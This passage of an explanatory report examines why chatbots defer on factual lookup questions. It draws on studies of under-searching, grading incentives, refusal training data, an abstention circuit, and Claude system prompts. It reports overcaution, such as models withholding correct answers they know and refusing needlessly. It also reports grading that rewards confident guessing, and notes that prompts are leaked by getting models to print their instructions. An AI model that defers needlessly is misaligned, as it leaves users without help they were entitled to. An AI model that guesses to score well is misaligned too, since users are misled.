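Searching too little probably explains some deferrals on recent or changing facts, but how many depends on the product. A model that doesn't search produces the behaviour users describe only if it also declines to answer. Mistral Small did both on 47% of the news questions, compared with 2.0% for GPT-5 mini and 3.5% for Grok 4 Fast. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast declined much more often after searching, on 12% of questions, partly because some questions were defective and had no findable answer. When a product like these two gives no answer, it is more likely to have searched and failed than not to have searched.

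A failure after the search can be mistaken for reluctance, because the user sees only that the chatbot declined to answer. In the same study, Claude 3.5 Haiku appeared to search on 124 news questions, then abstained on 79 of them. In 31 of those replies, it said it was abstaining because the date was in the future or fictional, as if it had never received the search results. Pathirage and Srijomkwan suspect that their own test software caused the problem.

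A tester can separate these cases by checking the record of tool calls for a search before each deferral, but should first verify that the record is accurate. In the study, a programming fault made the search indicator for Gemini 2.5 Flash positive in all 400 runs, whether or not the model had searched.

No one has counted how often chatbots offer to search instead of searching. A multiple-choice test can't record a reply that asks whether the user would like an up-to-date figure, and Kale's scoring would mark such a reply as wrong.

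Under-search can't explain deferrals on facts the model already knows, such as a ranking it can recite from memory, because those need no search. The cause must be the model's training or its instructions. Such deferrals were very rare in Pathirage and Srijomkwan's study, where the five models, without any tools, abstained on at most 0.5% of the textbook questions. But those questions were easy and didn't ask for long rankings or yearly figures.

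## What training and the network itself contribute

Training pushes models toward guessing as well as toward deferral, and researchers have studied the push toward guessing far more closely.

### Guessing begins in pretraining

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that pretraining produces confident wrong answers even when the training text contains no errors. A pretrained model gives each continuation roughly the probability it has in the text. If a fact appears in many documents, the model gives almost all of the probability to the right continuation. If a person's birthday appears nowhere, nothing in the text favours one date over another. But a sentence that begins "She was born on" still needs a date, so the model produces one that is almost always wrong.

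The proof compares writing statements with sorting them. Take a pile of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and sort them by calling a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Then

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and wrong replies, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from those in the training text. For a birthday, |V|/|E| is tiny because there are 364 wrong dates. If nothing distinguishes the right date from the others, the error rate when sorting is close to 50%, so the error rate when writing is close to 100%.

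In a simplified setting with arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues also show that a pretrained model's error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. A pretrained model will usually name the world's busiest port correctly because many texts mention it, but it will tend to make up a minor port's volume for 1994, which may appear in only one yearbook.

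Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve this. Models can still avoid errors by abstaining, as OpenAI's plain-language summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, points out. The earlier version of the paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), describes a program that answers a fixed set of questions and says "I don't know" to everything else. It would never be wrong, but it would no longer imitate the training text. A habit of abstaining therefore has to come mostly from post-training.

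### Right-or-wrong grading favours guessing

Post-training removes some of these wrong guesses, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models encourages them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". Any guess that might be right therefore scores higher on average than abstaining. A guess with a 5% chance of being right, for example, earns an average of 0.05 points.

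Of the ten tests the researchers examined from influential leaderboards, nine give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors. A chatbot that only names a trade journal could therefore score lower than one that lists ten ports in the wrong order.

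Leaderboards that count only correct answers can penalize attempts to reduce guessing. In one experiment, each of four leading models answered the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. For GPT-5, this check cut wrong answers from about 44% of the questions to about 14%. Correct answers also fell, from 49% to 42%, so such a leaderboard would rank the more careful version lower. If the scoring subtracted a point for each wrong answer, the check would instead raise GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.28. The other three models showed the same pattern.

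This evidence about incentives is incomplete. Kalai and colleagues note that developers use benchmark scores when choosing data and training methods, but don't measure how much weight any company gives those scores. Human raters' preferences also shape the model, and raters may like modest replies.

### The answer-or-defer threshold

A short calculation shows how such rewards combine. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs k points and a deferral earns r points. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, answering earns p − k(1 − p) on average. Answering pays when

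p − k(1 − p) > r

Adding k to both sides gives p(1 + k) > k + r, so the model should answer when

p > (k + r)/(1 + k)

The table gives this threshold for several costs and rewards.

| Cost of a wrong answer (k) | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| 3 | 75% | 80% | 85% |
| 9 | 90% | 92% | 94% |

Right-or-wrong grading sets the threshold at 0%. With a wrong-answer penalty of k = 1 and no reward for deferring, the model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. If raters also give 0.4 points for a courteous pointer to a trade journal, the threshold rises to 70%, and the model scores better by deferring on a question it would get right 60% of the time. A reward for politeness can therefore make the model reluctant to answer, especially when the penalty for wrong answers is small. Raising the reward r from 0 to 0.4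 raises the threshold by 40 percentage points when k is 0 but by only 4 points when k is 9.

Kalai and colleagues show that a penalty k for errors and a reward r for abstaining are interchangeable. A penalty of 3 with no reward sets the same 75% confidence threshold for answering as a reward of 0.75 with no penalty. (The 2025 version gives the penalty as 2, which doesn't fit its formula.) They also note that OpenAI's guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. That ranking allows r to be anything between −k (the score for an error) and 1 (the score for a correct answer), so it is compatible with any threshold between 0% and 100%.

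Moderate rewards for deferring can't explain why a model defers on facts it knows well. If its answer would be right nine times in ten and the penalty for a wrong answer, k, is 1, deferring scores higher on average only when its reward, r, is above 0.8, close to the 1 given for a correct answer.

A list is harder to get entirely right than a single answer. Suppose a model would name each of the ten largest ports correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others. It would get the whole list right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). If raters count a list with one mistake as wrong, a model trained to a 70% threshold should defer on the list but answer a question about any single port. This would fit complaints about rankings, but SimpleQA can't test it because each of its questions has a single answer.

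The threshold applies only if the grader can tell right answers from wrong ones. If raters never look up the ten ports, a list gets the same score s whether or not it is correct, and deferring scores higher whenever r is greater than s, however well the model knows the answer. Raters who distrust figures without a source would give lists a low score, which encourages deferral, while raters impressed by a confident list would give it a high score, which encourages answering. Companies keep most of their rating data private, so outsiders can't tell which kind of rater has had more influence.

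### How much different models hold back

Kalai and colleagues also ran the SimpleQA questions after telling the models that only correct answers count and that they should guess if unsure. This is in effect a forced-answer test, so comparing it with the ordinary run gives an estimate of how many correct answers each model withholds. For the first four models below, the shares of wrong and missing answers are calculated from published scores and may be off by about a percentage point. The last column is the increase in correct answers when the model is told to guess, divided by its total correct answers in that run.

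| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct when told to guess | Share of correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 71% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 50% | 2% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 49% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 46% | 20% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 21.8% | 27% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.2% | 0% |

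GPT-5-mini gave no answer to 63.2% of the questions. When told to guess, it left only 1.5% unanswered. Its correct answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its wrong answers by 55.9, so more than nine in ten of the answers it had withheld would have been wrong. However, the 5.8 points were more than a quarter of all the correct answers it gave when told to guess.

The comparison with o4-mini, an older OpenAI model, is the clearest evidence that training affects abstention. One model normally abstained on 63.2% of the questions and the other on 2.6%, but they got similar shares right when guessing, so a difference in knowledge can't explain the gap. The ChatGPT system prompt can't explain it either, because the researchers used the models through a service for developers. Training is therefore the most likely cause.

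Claude Opus 4.5 is the best published example of a leading model that withholds correct answers. It left about a third of the questions unanswered and withheld about a fifth of the correct answers it could give. It also guessed too much. When the instructions set a penalty of 3 or 9 points for each wrong answer, all four leading models, including Claude, scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered. Raising the level of confidence Claude requires before answering would make it withhold even more correct answers, while lowering it would produce more wrong ones. To reduce both errors, the model would have to better distinguish what it knows from what it doesn't.

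Post-training may make it harder for a model to judge what it knows. Kalai and colleagues reproduce charts showing that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well before reinforcement learning and less well afterwards. If a model is right 90% of the time on some kind of question but its training leaves it acting as if it were right 60% of the time, it will defer on facts it knows.

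These estimates include every kind of non-answer, not only deferrals, and SimpleQA is harder than most everyday lookups. Some of the extra correct answers may have been lucky guesses, and a stricter test of knowledge that used repeated attempts would lower the share counted as withheld.

### What models learn from examples of refusal

Post-training also gives models examples of how to decline. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) collected refusals from public post-training datasets and sorted them into 16 categories. Some cover requests that a model should not fulfil, such as help with a crime, and others cover requests that it cannot fulfil, including four categories that concern missing information.

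| Category | Why the model declines | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge cutoff | The event came after the model's training data | The port ranking for last month |
| Unknown information | Nobody knows the answer | The port ranking for 2040 |
| Training data limits | The fact existed but was missing from the training data | A minor port's volume in 1994 |
| Missing context | The user left out something necessary | "Is this port larger than Busan?" |

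The researchers found 8,650 refusals, more than half of them in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations between users and chatbots. A new model trained on such conversations learns to imitate the older models in them. If an older model told a user that it had no real-time information, the new one may repeat the claim even if it has a search tool.

The number of refusals found doesn't show how common they are in training data, because the researchers started with a few known refusals and searched for similar replies instead of sampling at random. The datasets behind commercial chatbots are mostly private, and some public ones have had refusals removed on purpose. The study also did not test whether training on these refusals makes a model decline questions it could answer.

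It does reveal a labelling problem that could lead to unwarranted deferrals. Four people labelled the same 501 refusals, and all four chose the same single category for only 27% of them. They often confused "training data limits" with other kinds of missing information, such as "knowledge cutoff", because telling these apart requires knowing what the training data contained. People who write example replies for a model face the same difficulty. A writer who isn't sure whether the model has learned a port's volume may write a refusal to be safe. If the model had learned the figure, the example trains it to withhold an answer it could have given.

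A model may also learn the wrong rule from correct examples. Suppose a dataset contains many questions about the "latest" price or the "current" officeholder, each followed by a statement that the model has no recent information. From these examples, the model could learn to decline when a fact is too new, or to decline whenever a question is about something that changes. Under the second rule, it would also refuse to give last year's port ranking, even though it could answer correctly. von Recum and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues, who trained models to refuse questions outside their knowledge and found that the ability carried over to other tasks. This shows that refusal can spread beyond the training examples, but not that it spreads to questions the model can answer.

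Training examples can encourage guessing too. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning a model on facts new to it could at first reduce false statements but later increase them. So whether an example helps depends partly on what the model already knows, which the person writing the example usually can't see.

The main gap in von Recum and colleagues' refusal study, for the complaint about lookup questions, is that its definition leaves out replies that fail to do what the user asked without openly declining. A reply that just names a trade journal and wishes the user luck may belong to that group. Readers can't tell from the study how many such examples the datasets contain.

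### Whether rewards for short replies shorten lists

A reward for short replies would raise the threshold for answering. If the extra length of an answer carries a penalty of c points, answering has the higher expected score when p > (k + r + c)/(1 + k). With k = 1 and r = 0, a penalty of 0.2 raises the threshold from 50% to 60%. If raters prefer longer replies, c is negative, and a bonus of 0.2 lowers the threshold to 40%.

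The same rule can apply to each item in a list. A model that is almost certain of Shanghai and Singapore but less sure of the tenth port would include the first two and might omit the tenth. A reward for brevity would therefore tend to produce partial lists, and would cause full deferrals mainly where graders score the list as a whole.

There is more reason to expect training to reward length. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that if training rewards verbosity and confidence over accuracy, models will learn to produce detailed fabrications. This argument is theoretical, and the paper does not measure raters' preferences. Kalai and colleagues add that language models used as graders sometimes accept long answers that are wrong. Either tendency would favour a full list of ports, right or wrong, over a one-line pointer to a website.

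Neither Ma and Liu's word counts nor Anthropic's 100-word limit in Claude Code shows that training for short replies causes chatbots to cut lists short. It is even less clear whether such training affects deferral.

### A default of not answering

Researchers can also look inside a network for the parts that lead it to answer or abstain. In 2025, Anthropic described a circuit (a group of connected parts) in one Claude model that leads it to decline to answer by default. Recognising a familiar name suppresses this circuit, and the model answers.

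This arrangement could fail in two ways. The model might recognise a name without knowing the fact the user wants. Recognition would then switch off the default, and the model would guess. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) refers to earlier studies in which circuits that recognise names misfired and led to false answers. The model might also know a port's volume but fail to recognise the port's name, perhaps because the user spelled it unusually. The default would then stay on, and the model would abstain when it could have answered.

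A finding about familiar names in one model may not extend to a request such as "What are the ten largest ports in the world?", which names no port. Something other than a familiar name would have to suppress the default, perhaps the topic, the form of the question or knowledge of the answer.

### The commit-abstain circuit

Nguyen and colleagues looked for the parts that control abstention in ten open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. The models had between 3 and 14 billion weights, far fewer than the leading commercial models. The test questions came from three datasets: one of open questions with and without known answers, one of questions about a supplied passage, and one of questions that required combining facts from several documents.

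These models process text in layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one word to another, and an MLP block, which transforms the information at each position. The heads and MLPs add their outputs to a running total, and the final total determines a score for every possible next word or word fragment.

The researchers used these scores to define a "commit-abstain margin":

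margin = highest score for a word that begins an answer − highest score for a word that begins an abstention

The model is set to answer if the margin is positive and to abstain if it is negative. This sign matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases, so the choice is usually clear before the model writes anything. Because the parts add their outputs, the researchers could estimate how much each part contributed to the margin.

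To find the parts of a model that matter, the researchers gave each part an adjustable gate that could weaken its output. They first tuned all the gates together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then added pressure to open every gate and, separately, to close every gate. Gates on unimportant parts followed the pressure. The researchers labelled parts whose gates stayed open despite pressure to close as commitment-promoting, and parts whose gates stayed closed despite pressure to open as abstention-promoting. The two groups together made up a median of 5.2% of a model's parts.

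The parts that promoted commitment tended to be in earlier layers. Support for answering built up through the first 80% of the layers, whether or not the model ended up answering. When the model correctly abstained, the margin fell sharply only after that point. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the abstention signal is present but often too late and too weak to reverse the earlier push toward an answer.

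They checked this by amplifying the output of each group up to threefold. The table shows the average error rates.

| Change to the network | Abstains on an answerable question | Answers an unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| Commitment-promoting parts amplified | 21.0% | 41.8% |
| Abstention-promoting parts amplified | 41.5% | 19.7% |

The changes show that these parts influence whether a model answers. But the two error rates total 61 to 63 points in every row, so amplification mostly exchanged one error for the other. It works like moving the threshold between answering and deferring, and does not improve the model's judgement of which questions it should answer.

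Amplifying the commitment-promoting parts to ten times their normal output almost eliminated abstention on answerable questions, but amplifying the abstention-promoting parts even to a thousand times their normal output did not eliminate answers to unanswerable questions. This supports the view that abstention is the weaker signal in these models.

The results of removing parts were less consistent. Without the abstention-promoting parts, models switched from abstaining to answering in 17.1% of cases and in the other direction in 7.8%, as expected. Removing the commitment-promoting parts should have increased abstention, but 31.7% of cases switched to answering and only 3.4% to abstaining. Nguyen and colleagues explain that these parts help the model separate answerable from unanswerable questions, so removing them damages that ability. The gating method also classifies parts by how their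 contribution differs between the two kinds of question, so a part called "commitment-promoting" may do more than push for an answer.

The networks also contained unused information about whether to answer. The researchers trained a small separate program to decide from the circuit's activity whether the model should answer. It made the right decision 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for decisions based on the margin, and abstentions on answerable questions fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. If half the questions were answerable, as the published figures imply, the share of unanswerable questions that the model answered also fell, to roughly 25%. A similar program trained on randomly chosen parts outside the circuit did hardly better than the margin. On two datasets not used in training, the circuit-based program was still 6.9 points more accurate than the margin on average.

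The 32.0% abstention rate on answerable questions probably overstates the models' reluctance to answer. A question could count as answerable even if a small model had not learned the fact or could not find it in the passage, so some abstentions were probably justified. Nguyen and colleagues did not run a forced-answer test, which would have identified the unwarranted ones.

The method may also miss the replies that users complain about. It classifies a reply as an abstention only if it opens with a phrase such as "Don't know" or "Insufficient evidence", so a reply that begins "For the latest ranking, see" would probably count as an answer. The circuit is therefore better evidence about replies like "I don't know" than about replies that send users to a website.

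### Facts that models hold but don't state

A model can also fail to state a fact even when it doesn't abstain. *Inside-Out* (2025) compares what models express in their answers with what they encode internally. It defines a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, in which the model scores the correct answer higher. If a question has two correct answers, perhaps different wordings of the same name, and three incorrect ones, there are six pairs. A model that scores the correct answer higher in five of them has a knowledge score of 5/6, or 83%.

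The researchers generated 1,000 answers to each question and had a language model label them as correct or incorrect. They found strong signs of "hidden knowledge", meaning that a model encodes more than its answers express. In extreme cases, the model ranked the correct answer above all the incorrect ones but almost never produced it. An answer that doesn't appear in 1,000 independent attempts probably has less than a 0.3% chance of appearing on any one attempt.

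A forced-answer test with ten attempts would classify such a fact as unknown. This is reasonable for most purposes, because a user can't benefit from knowledge that the model almost never expresses. But the unwarranted deferral rate therefore doesn't measure knowledge that further training might make available.

In the hidden-knowledge experiments, the model gave other answers instead of the correct one, so it failed to retrieve the fact even while trying to answer. Hidden knowledge therefore doesn't show that models are reluctant to answer. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5-mini came closer to reluctance when they withheld answers, because an instruction to guess was enough to elicit some of them.

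### When a default amounts to reluctance

A network that abstains by default counts as reluctant to answer only if the default often stays active when the model could have answered correctly. If knowing a fact reliably suppresses the default, the model answers every question it can and abstains on the rest.

The strength of the default also matters less than how well the model separates known facts from unknown ones. Suppose a model has an internal signal that it knows the answer, which appears for 95% of the facts it knows and 5% of those it doesn't. If it answers only when the signal appears, it will withhold 5% of the answers it could give. If those rates are 70% and 30%, it will withhold 30%, even if the default works the same way. The better program that Nguyen and colleagues built from existing activity suggests that the models they tested had a fairly good signal but used it poorly.

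The same weakness explains why a model that abstains by default still guesses. A familiar name can lead it to answer even when it lacks the particular fact, and training that rewards correct answers without penalising wrong ones does not correct this. In the open models, an early tendency to answer often persisted despite a later signal to abstain. The same model can therefore invent a minor port's volume for 1994 in one conversation and withhold a ranking it knows in the next.

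## What system prompts and company policies contribute

Written instructions can strengthen or restrain a trained tendency to defer, and Anthropic's instructions to Claude do both. They are also the best-documented case. Willison (2026) writes in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* that Anthropic is the only major AI company that publishes the system prompts for its chat products.

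### Instructions to do the lookup

Anthropic's first system prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, dated 16 April 2026, came close to forbidding what users complain about. If a tool could supply missing information, the model had to call it before asking the person. Anthropic wrote that acting with tools "is preferred over asking the person to do the lookup themselves". In the same passage, it told the model to search again after off-target results, to answer from what a tool returned instead of leaving the person to read through it, and to carry each task through to a complete answer. An answer was complete if it covered what the person had asked, even in a single line.

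The April prompt also had an early form of the rule about missing tools. The model could say "I don't have access to X" only after it had searched for a hidden tool and found none.

Willison noticed that this material was new in Opus 4.7. A year earlier, in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, Willison (2025) had compared system prompts to warning signs, whose presence suggests that somebody once did what they forbid. On that reading, earlier Claude models handed lookups back to people often enough for Anthropic to write a rule about it. The rule about hidden tools has a simpler explanation, which is that Claude's chat product seemed to have just gained a way to search for tools and the model needed instructions for using it.

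Anthropic did not keep these rules in every later prompt:

| Prompt | Use a tool before asking the person | Check for a tool before claiming to lack one | Direct the person to web search if knowledge may be out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, 17 February 2026 | No | No | Yes |
| Opus 4.7, 16 April 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fable 5.1, 1 September 2026 | No | No | Yes |
| Opus 4.7, 9 November 2026 | Only for personal details | Yes | Yes |
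| Opus 5, 9 November 2026 | No | No | Yes |

In the later Opus 4.7 prompt, Anthropic tells the model that it can search for tools freely and without permission. One example is the lookup question "did my team win last night", for which the model should find out which team the person follows and then fetch the score, without asking them.

Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) contains neither rule in its entry of 9 November. The instruction to direct people to web search is older, since Anthropic gave it to Sonnet 4.6 in February. The Opus 5 prompt therefore differs from the April one in lacking the rules that offset this instruction.

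Anthropic may have dropped the instruction about looking things up because newer models no longer need it. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its more advanced models. Anthropic may also have moved the instruction into text it doesn't publish. The instruction's removal from the published prompt therefore doesn't show that Anthropic stopped caring whether Claude looks things up.

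Removing a rule from a system prompt also doesn't prove that the model has stopped doing what the rule was meant to prevent. The Opus 4.6 prompt told Claude to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Anthropic dropped the rule for Opus 4.7, and Willison presumed that the new model no longer overused those words. The rule returned in the September prompt for Fable 5.1 and the November prompt for Opus 5.

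A system prompt can show what the company wanted from a model on a certain date, but not how the model behaved. Prompts do affect behavior. In its safety tests of Opus 5, Anthropic found that the model handled harmful requests better with the Claude app's instructions than through the API with no prompt. Nobody has published such a comparison for lookup questions.

### Instructions to send the person elsewhere

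Under the Opus 5 prompt, as under the Opus 4.7 prompt, the model should give a hedged answer to questions about current news. If it isn't certain that something it recalls is true, it should say so and suggest turning on search. Wherever its knowledge could be out of date, it should say so and direct the person to web search.

The last rule is the most likely to produce a deferral. It applies to almost any ranking, price or yearly figure, and it doesn't repeat the instruction to answer first. A model could follow this rule by replying only "This may have changed, so please turn on web search."

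Other parts of the prompt weaken the case for that reading. Anthropic tells Opus 5 to help by default and to decline only when helping would create a concrete, specific risk of serious harm. It also tells the model to keep caveats brief and devote most of the response to the main answer. Suppose a user with search turned off asks Opus 5 for the ten largest ports. The model's reliable knowledge ends in May 2026, so it may well know the ranking for 2025. To follow all the rules, it should name the ten ports, give the year, and add a sentence about searching for newer figures. If it only suggested searching, it would be giving one sentence in the prompt too much weight.

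The wording has also become slightly less strict. In April, Anthropic told Opus 4.7 to say so whenever it was not "absolutely certain" of what it recalled. A model that took this literally would have added a caveat to nearly everything. The November prompts drop the word "absolutely".

Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) makes a finer distinction between hedging and abstaining, as a user would want. If the model can't verify a specific figure, it should say so when it states the figure. If it has no real basis for one, it should say that it doesn't know. Without search, however, the model can't verify any of the ten port volumes, so if it followed the instruction literally, it would attach a warning to each.

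The Fable prompt also contains a rule that could shorten lists. It allows the model to spread an answer over several turns and tell the person that it has more to add, so a user who asked for ten ports might get three and an offer of the rest. In the April prompt for Opus 4.7, Anthropic had instead asked for a complete answer without stopping partway. Neither prompt discourages rankings themselves, and the April prompt's general rule against bullet points exempts lists and rankings that the person asks for.

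For some lookup questions, Anthropic tells Claude outright to withhold the answer:

| Question | Instruction | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| How much does a Claude subscription cost? | Say that it doesn't know and name the support site | Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 |
| What is the dose of this over-the-counter medicine for my child? (no search) | Give no number from memory; refer to the label, a pharmacist or the doctor | Opus 5 |
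| What is the usual dose of this illegal drug? | Give no dose; warn of overdose signs and dangerous combinations; may name harm-reduction sites | Fable 5.1 |
| What are the words of this recent song? | Decline and offer to describe the song | Fable 5.1 |
| A question about tall buildings, from someone who has mentioned distress | Withhold anything usable for self-harm and respond to the distress | Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 |

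The question about price comes closest to the complaint. A wrong price does little harm, and the model may have learned one that is still correct. If so, Anthropic has told it to defer needlessly, and "doesn't know" is inaccurate. Anthropic's reason is that Claude has no access to product documentation and details may have changed. The rule covers anything related to Claude or Anthropic, so a tester should keep questions about the chatbot's own maker out of a general test set.

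The rule on song lyrics shows that a model can decline to answer for legal reasons. *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) suggests that the timing was no coincidence, because Anthropic added the rule within days of news that two music publishers were suing it over lyrics. The model should decline even when it is merely unsure whether a song is old enough to be in the public domain, regardless of how well it remembers the words.

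The rule on children's medicine is recent too. It was absent from the April prompt for Opus 4.7 and the September prompt for Fable 5.1, but was in Opus 5's prompt by 30 October. It applies only if the person says the medicine is for a child, and it exempts healthcare professionals asking for work. So the same question about a dose can get a number in one conversation and a referral in another, under the same prompt.

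### Search instructions that leaked

The published prompts contain little about when Claude should search. Anthropic doesn't publish the descriptions of Claude's tools. In April, Willison asked Claude to list its tools and got 23 names, including web search, a weather service and a source of sports data.

In September, Willison asked Fable 5.1 about ending abusive conversations and got detailed rules that were not in the published prompt. According to the model's reply, blocks of text for particular features follow the core prompt, including guidelines on web search and citations. A model's account of why it gave an earlier reply is weak evidence, but its description of its instructions is stronger evidence because they are text in its context. Willison concluded that crucial portions of the prompt remain unpublished.

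Outsiders know about the search instructions only through leaked prompts. Users often obtain these by getting a model to print its own instructions, so the texts can contain gaps and errors. Anthropic has not confirmed that the texts described here are accurate.

The 2025 text, from the time of Claude 4, is the most relevant to the complaint. Press accounts describe a class of questions that Claude was supposed to answer from memory before offering to search. Yearly statistics were among the examples, and a trade journal's annual ranking of ports would fit. A user who asked for the ten largest ports should therefore have received ten names, followed by an offer to look for a newer ranking.

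That reply answers the question rather than deferring it. But a model that had learned to end such replies with an offer to search might sometimes give only the offer, especially if it was unsure of the list. Some users may also have called the full reply lazy because Claude asked whether to use its search tool instead of using it.

By spring 2026 Anthropic seems to have reversed the instruction. *Claude Opus 4.7 — System Prompt Diff* compares a leaked prompt dated 20 March with one dated 17 April. The April text has a new section at the top, under which Claude should search first "instead of answering from its priors and offering to check". Answering and offering to check was almost exactly the 2025 instruction.

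*claude-opus-4.8 and claude-fable-5 claude.ai system prompt diff* contains a similar section from June. According to the leaked text, Claude must search before answering any factual question about the present-day world, such as what something costs or whether a law still applies, and confidence "is not an excuse to skip search".

The April leak has a section called "tool_discovery" between the rules on handling criticism and those on the knowledge cutoff. The prompt that Anthropic published that month had no such section, but the one it published for Opus 4.7 on 30 October has it in the same position. This supports the leak, because if the comparison appeared online when its dates suggest, whoever posted it had seen text that Anthropic had not yet published.

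The March prompt was for Sonnet 4.6 and the April prompt was for Opus 4.7, so Anthropic may have written the new section for Opus 4.7 without changing its policy for other models. If the instruction was meant for all Claude models, it should have made Claude offer to search less often from April 2026 onwards, at least in chats with search turned on, and search unnecessarily more often. In Amani and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 already searched on most prompts without any of this text.

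The leaked and published prompts also conflict less than they appear to, because they apply to different settings. The published text is used when search is off and instructs Claude to suggest web search to users, since only they can turn it on, while the leaked text is used when search is on and instructs Claude to do the searching itself. Users who don't know that search is off will see Claude refer them to web search and may mistake this for reluctance.

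### General guidelines on helpfulness

Companies also publish broader guidelines, which they use in training. Anthropic states that it post-trained Claude Sonnet 5.5 to behave in line with the values in Claude's constitution, a document on how the model should act. Any reluctance to answer lookup questions that came from such guidelines would therefore be in the model's weights.

In the January 2026 version of its guidance for Claude, Anthropic wrote that failing to help usually has a downside, even when it is justified, and treated excessive caution as a real risk alongside harm. It also asked Claude to be calibrated, meaning its stated confidence should match how often it is right. These principles discourage unwarranted deferrals but leave the model to judge when a deferral is warranted.

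OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. Under its 2025 editions, models should take on laborious tasks without complaint and prefer a finished product to one the user has to complete. These editions also rank the possible outcomes of a factual question from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

This order is more useful than a plain choice between answering and abstaining, because it gives the model a middle course. Suppose, with invented scores, that a confident answer earns 1 point if right and loses 1 if wrong, a hedged answer earns 0.8 or loses 0.3, and no answer earns nothing. If p is the probability that the answer is right, hedging beats silence when

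0.8p − 0.3(1 − p) > 0

which means when p is above about 27%. A confident answer beats a hedged one when p is above about 78%. Between those values the model should give its answer with a caveat.

If hedging weren't possible, the model would need to be at least 50% sure before answering. Allowing hedges therefore weakens the case for deferring. Different scores would move the boundaries, but a hedged list of ports will still be the best reply over some range of confidence, as long as a hedge reduces the penalty for an error more than it reduces the reward for a right answer.

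### Deliberate deflection of election questions

Google's restriction on election questions is the clearest case of a company choosing deferral. Before the 2024 elections, Google began limiting what its Gemini chatbot would answer about them, and Gemini told people to try Google Search instead. Google said it did this out of caution, and its ownership of the search engine is not evidence of a commercial motive.

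This kind of restriction applies whether or not the model knows the answer. Gemini could probably have answered lookup questions with settled answers, such as the date of an election or an officeholder's party. The restriction was also broad enough to affect some of the Tow Center's requests to identify a news article, which have little to do with influencing a vote.

Anthropic took a different approach in the Opus 5 prompt of 9 November 2026. If a user asks who a candidate is or where a party stands, the model should describe their background, positions and record without adding arguments for or against them. If the user asks for a judgement, it should answer fully and then give the strongest arguments on the other side in a few sentences. If the user wants help deciding how to vote, it should help as fully as it can and leave the final choice to them. It should not fill out a ballot or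 open by saying what it won't do.

Under these rules, the model should answer factual questions about candidates. The prompt also mentions directing people to better resources, but only in addition to giving helpful information. The knowledge cutoff remains a problem because Opus 5's reliable knowledge ends in May 2026, and several American states chose their candidates for that November's elections after May. With search off, the model would either have no list of candidates or have to present its list as possibly outdated.

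The prompt is dated six days after Americans voted in the midterm elections on 3 November 2026, which limits what it shows about them. The September prompt for Fable 5.1 and the 9 November prompt for Opus 4.7 have only general rules on political balance, so Claude models did not all have the same instructions.

Anthropic tested Opus 5 for election integrity in multi-turn conversations before releasing it, and reports fewer failed and borderline responses than from Opus 4.8. Such a test can reward a model for declining to answer, so a good score doesn't show that voters got their questions answered. To measure that, researchers would need to ask each chatbot ordinary questions about dates, candidates and polling places in the weeks before the vote, and count how often it answered.

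### Whether cost explains deferral

Users have suspected since 2023 that chatbots avoid work to save their makers money. Companies certainly do limit how much work their chatbots do, as Perplexity did with the question about Maduro. Cost can even affect the layout of a prompt. The current date comes near the end of the Fable 5.1 prompt, which Willison says makes sense for caching (storing processed text so that the computer doesn't have to process it again).

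It is harder to connect cost with deferral. Xie and colleagues' weights allow a rough comparison, with each search counting as much as 500 written tokens. Assume that listing ten ports from memory takes 100 tokens and that an offer to search takes 40. Searching and then answering costs about 1,000, as in the earlier example. If a share q of users accept the offer, its average cost is

40 + 1,000q

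If half of users accept the offer, the figure comes to 540. This is a little over half the figure for searching at once, but more than five times that for answering from memory. An offer has a lower figure than an answer from memory only if fewer than 6% of users accept it.

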